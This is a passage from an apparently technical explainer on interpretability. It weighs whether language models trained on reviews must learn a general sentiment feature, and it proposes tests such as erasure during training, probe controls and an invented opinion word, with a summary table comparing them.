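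The necessity claim is more plausible if it means that a network needs sentiment to minimize its loss on opinion words, even when it can use everything else that predicts them. To test this version, a researcher could train two networks of the same size on the same reviews, using the star ratings to keep erasing sentiment from one of them throughout training. Unlike an ablation after training, this gives the network time to adapt, so the difference in loss would come much closer to measuring how much sentiment helps predict those words.

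The incentive claim predicts a gap of a few bits per review, mostly on later opinion words. The necessity claim predicts that no amount of extra size or training will close the gap on those words. Probability theory supports the necessity claim's prediction, since predictions that ignore tone can't reach the lowest possible loss on words that depend on it. So if the gap did close, researchers should first suspect that the network still stored sentiment despite the erasure, for instance in a form that a linear method can't detect.

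The claim that the network must have one general sentiment feature is more open to counterexamples. A network could link "awful" to "refund" and "broke" to "avoid" separately, and its outputs would still follow the tone. To test for a general feature, we could teach the model an invented word, "blick", in a few unfavourable reviews that all mention refunds. If the model has a general sentiment feature, "blick" should then also make "avoid", "shoddy" and "disappointed" more likely, whereas if it has only separate links, "blick" should mainly affect "refund".

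Failing to find a sentiment neuron would not undermine the claim, because the same information can be spread over many neurons without changing the loss. Deleting neurons one at a time also can't rule out a group of neurons that represents sentiment together. Sajjad and colleagues point out that finding such a group by ablation would require testing every combination, and 4,096 neurons form more than 8 million pairs alone.

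Failing to find a linear direction for sentiment doesn't show that the model hasn't learned it. Suppose favourable reviews produce the activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and unfavourable ones produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear probe can separate them, but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every favourable review and −1 for every unfavourable one. A probe may also fail because it is applied at the wrong token, since a transformer can compute the tone just before using it. Or the labels may be wrong for the test, since a star rating describes the whole review and the model may track only the tone of the current passage.

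Researchers can quickly check a supposed counterexample by looking at the model's predictions. If "great" becomes more likely after praise and "awful" after complaints, the model has information about tone, even if probes didn't find it. A very powerful probe can mislead in the other direction, because it could work out sentiment from any network that merely retains the words. Sentiment should therefore count as unrecoverable only when probes do no better on the trained network than on an untrained one of the same size, and the predictions don't follow the tone.

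### The tests side by side

| Test | Result that supports the claim | Result that damages it | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with an untrained network and word counts | Training adds a lot, even with few labels | Random weights do as well | The 2017 network leads by about 9 points on film-review sentences and not at all on opinion polarity |
| Give the probe random labels | It reads sentiment much better than random labels | It learns both equally well | Hewitt and Liang tested parts of speech; a single neuron leaves little room for memorising |
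| Remove the feature and count the extra bits | Loss rises mainly on later opinion words | No rise, or the same rise on every word | *LEACE* measured it for parts of speech; apparently nobody has for sentiment |
| Train on text where tone predicts less | The feature weakens as the saving shrinks | The feature stays as strong | Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar for truth; apparently untested for sentiment |
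| Follow the feature through training | It appears as the loss on opinion words falls | The loss falls well before the feature appears, or the feature comes long before any use | Sentiment is easier to read at lower loss, but the timing on opinion words is unknown |
| Teach the model a new opinion word | Predictions change for all opinion words | Only words seen with the new one change | Apparently untested |
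| Train a network with sentiment erased | It never matches an ordinary network on opinion words | It matches, and nobody can recover sentiment from it | Apparently untested; matching the 2017 network's average loss looks easy |
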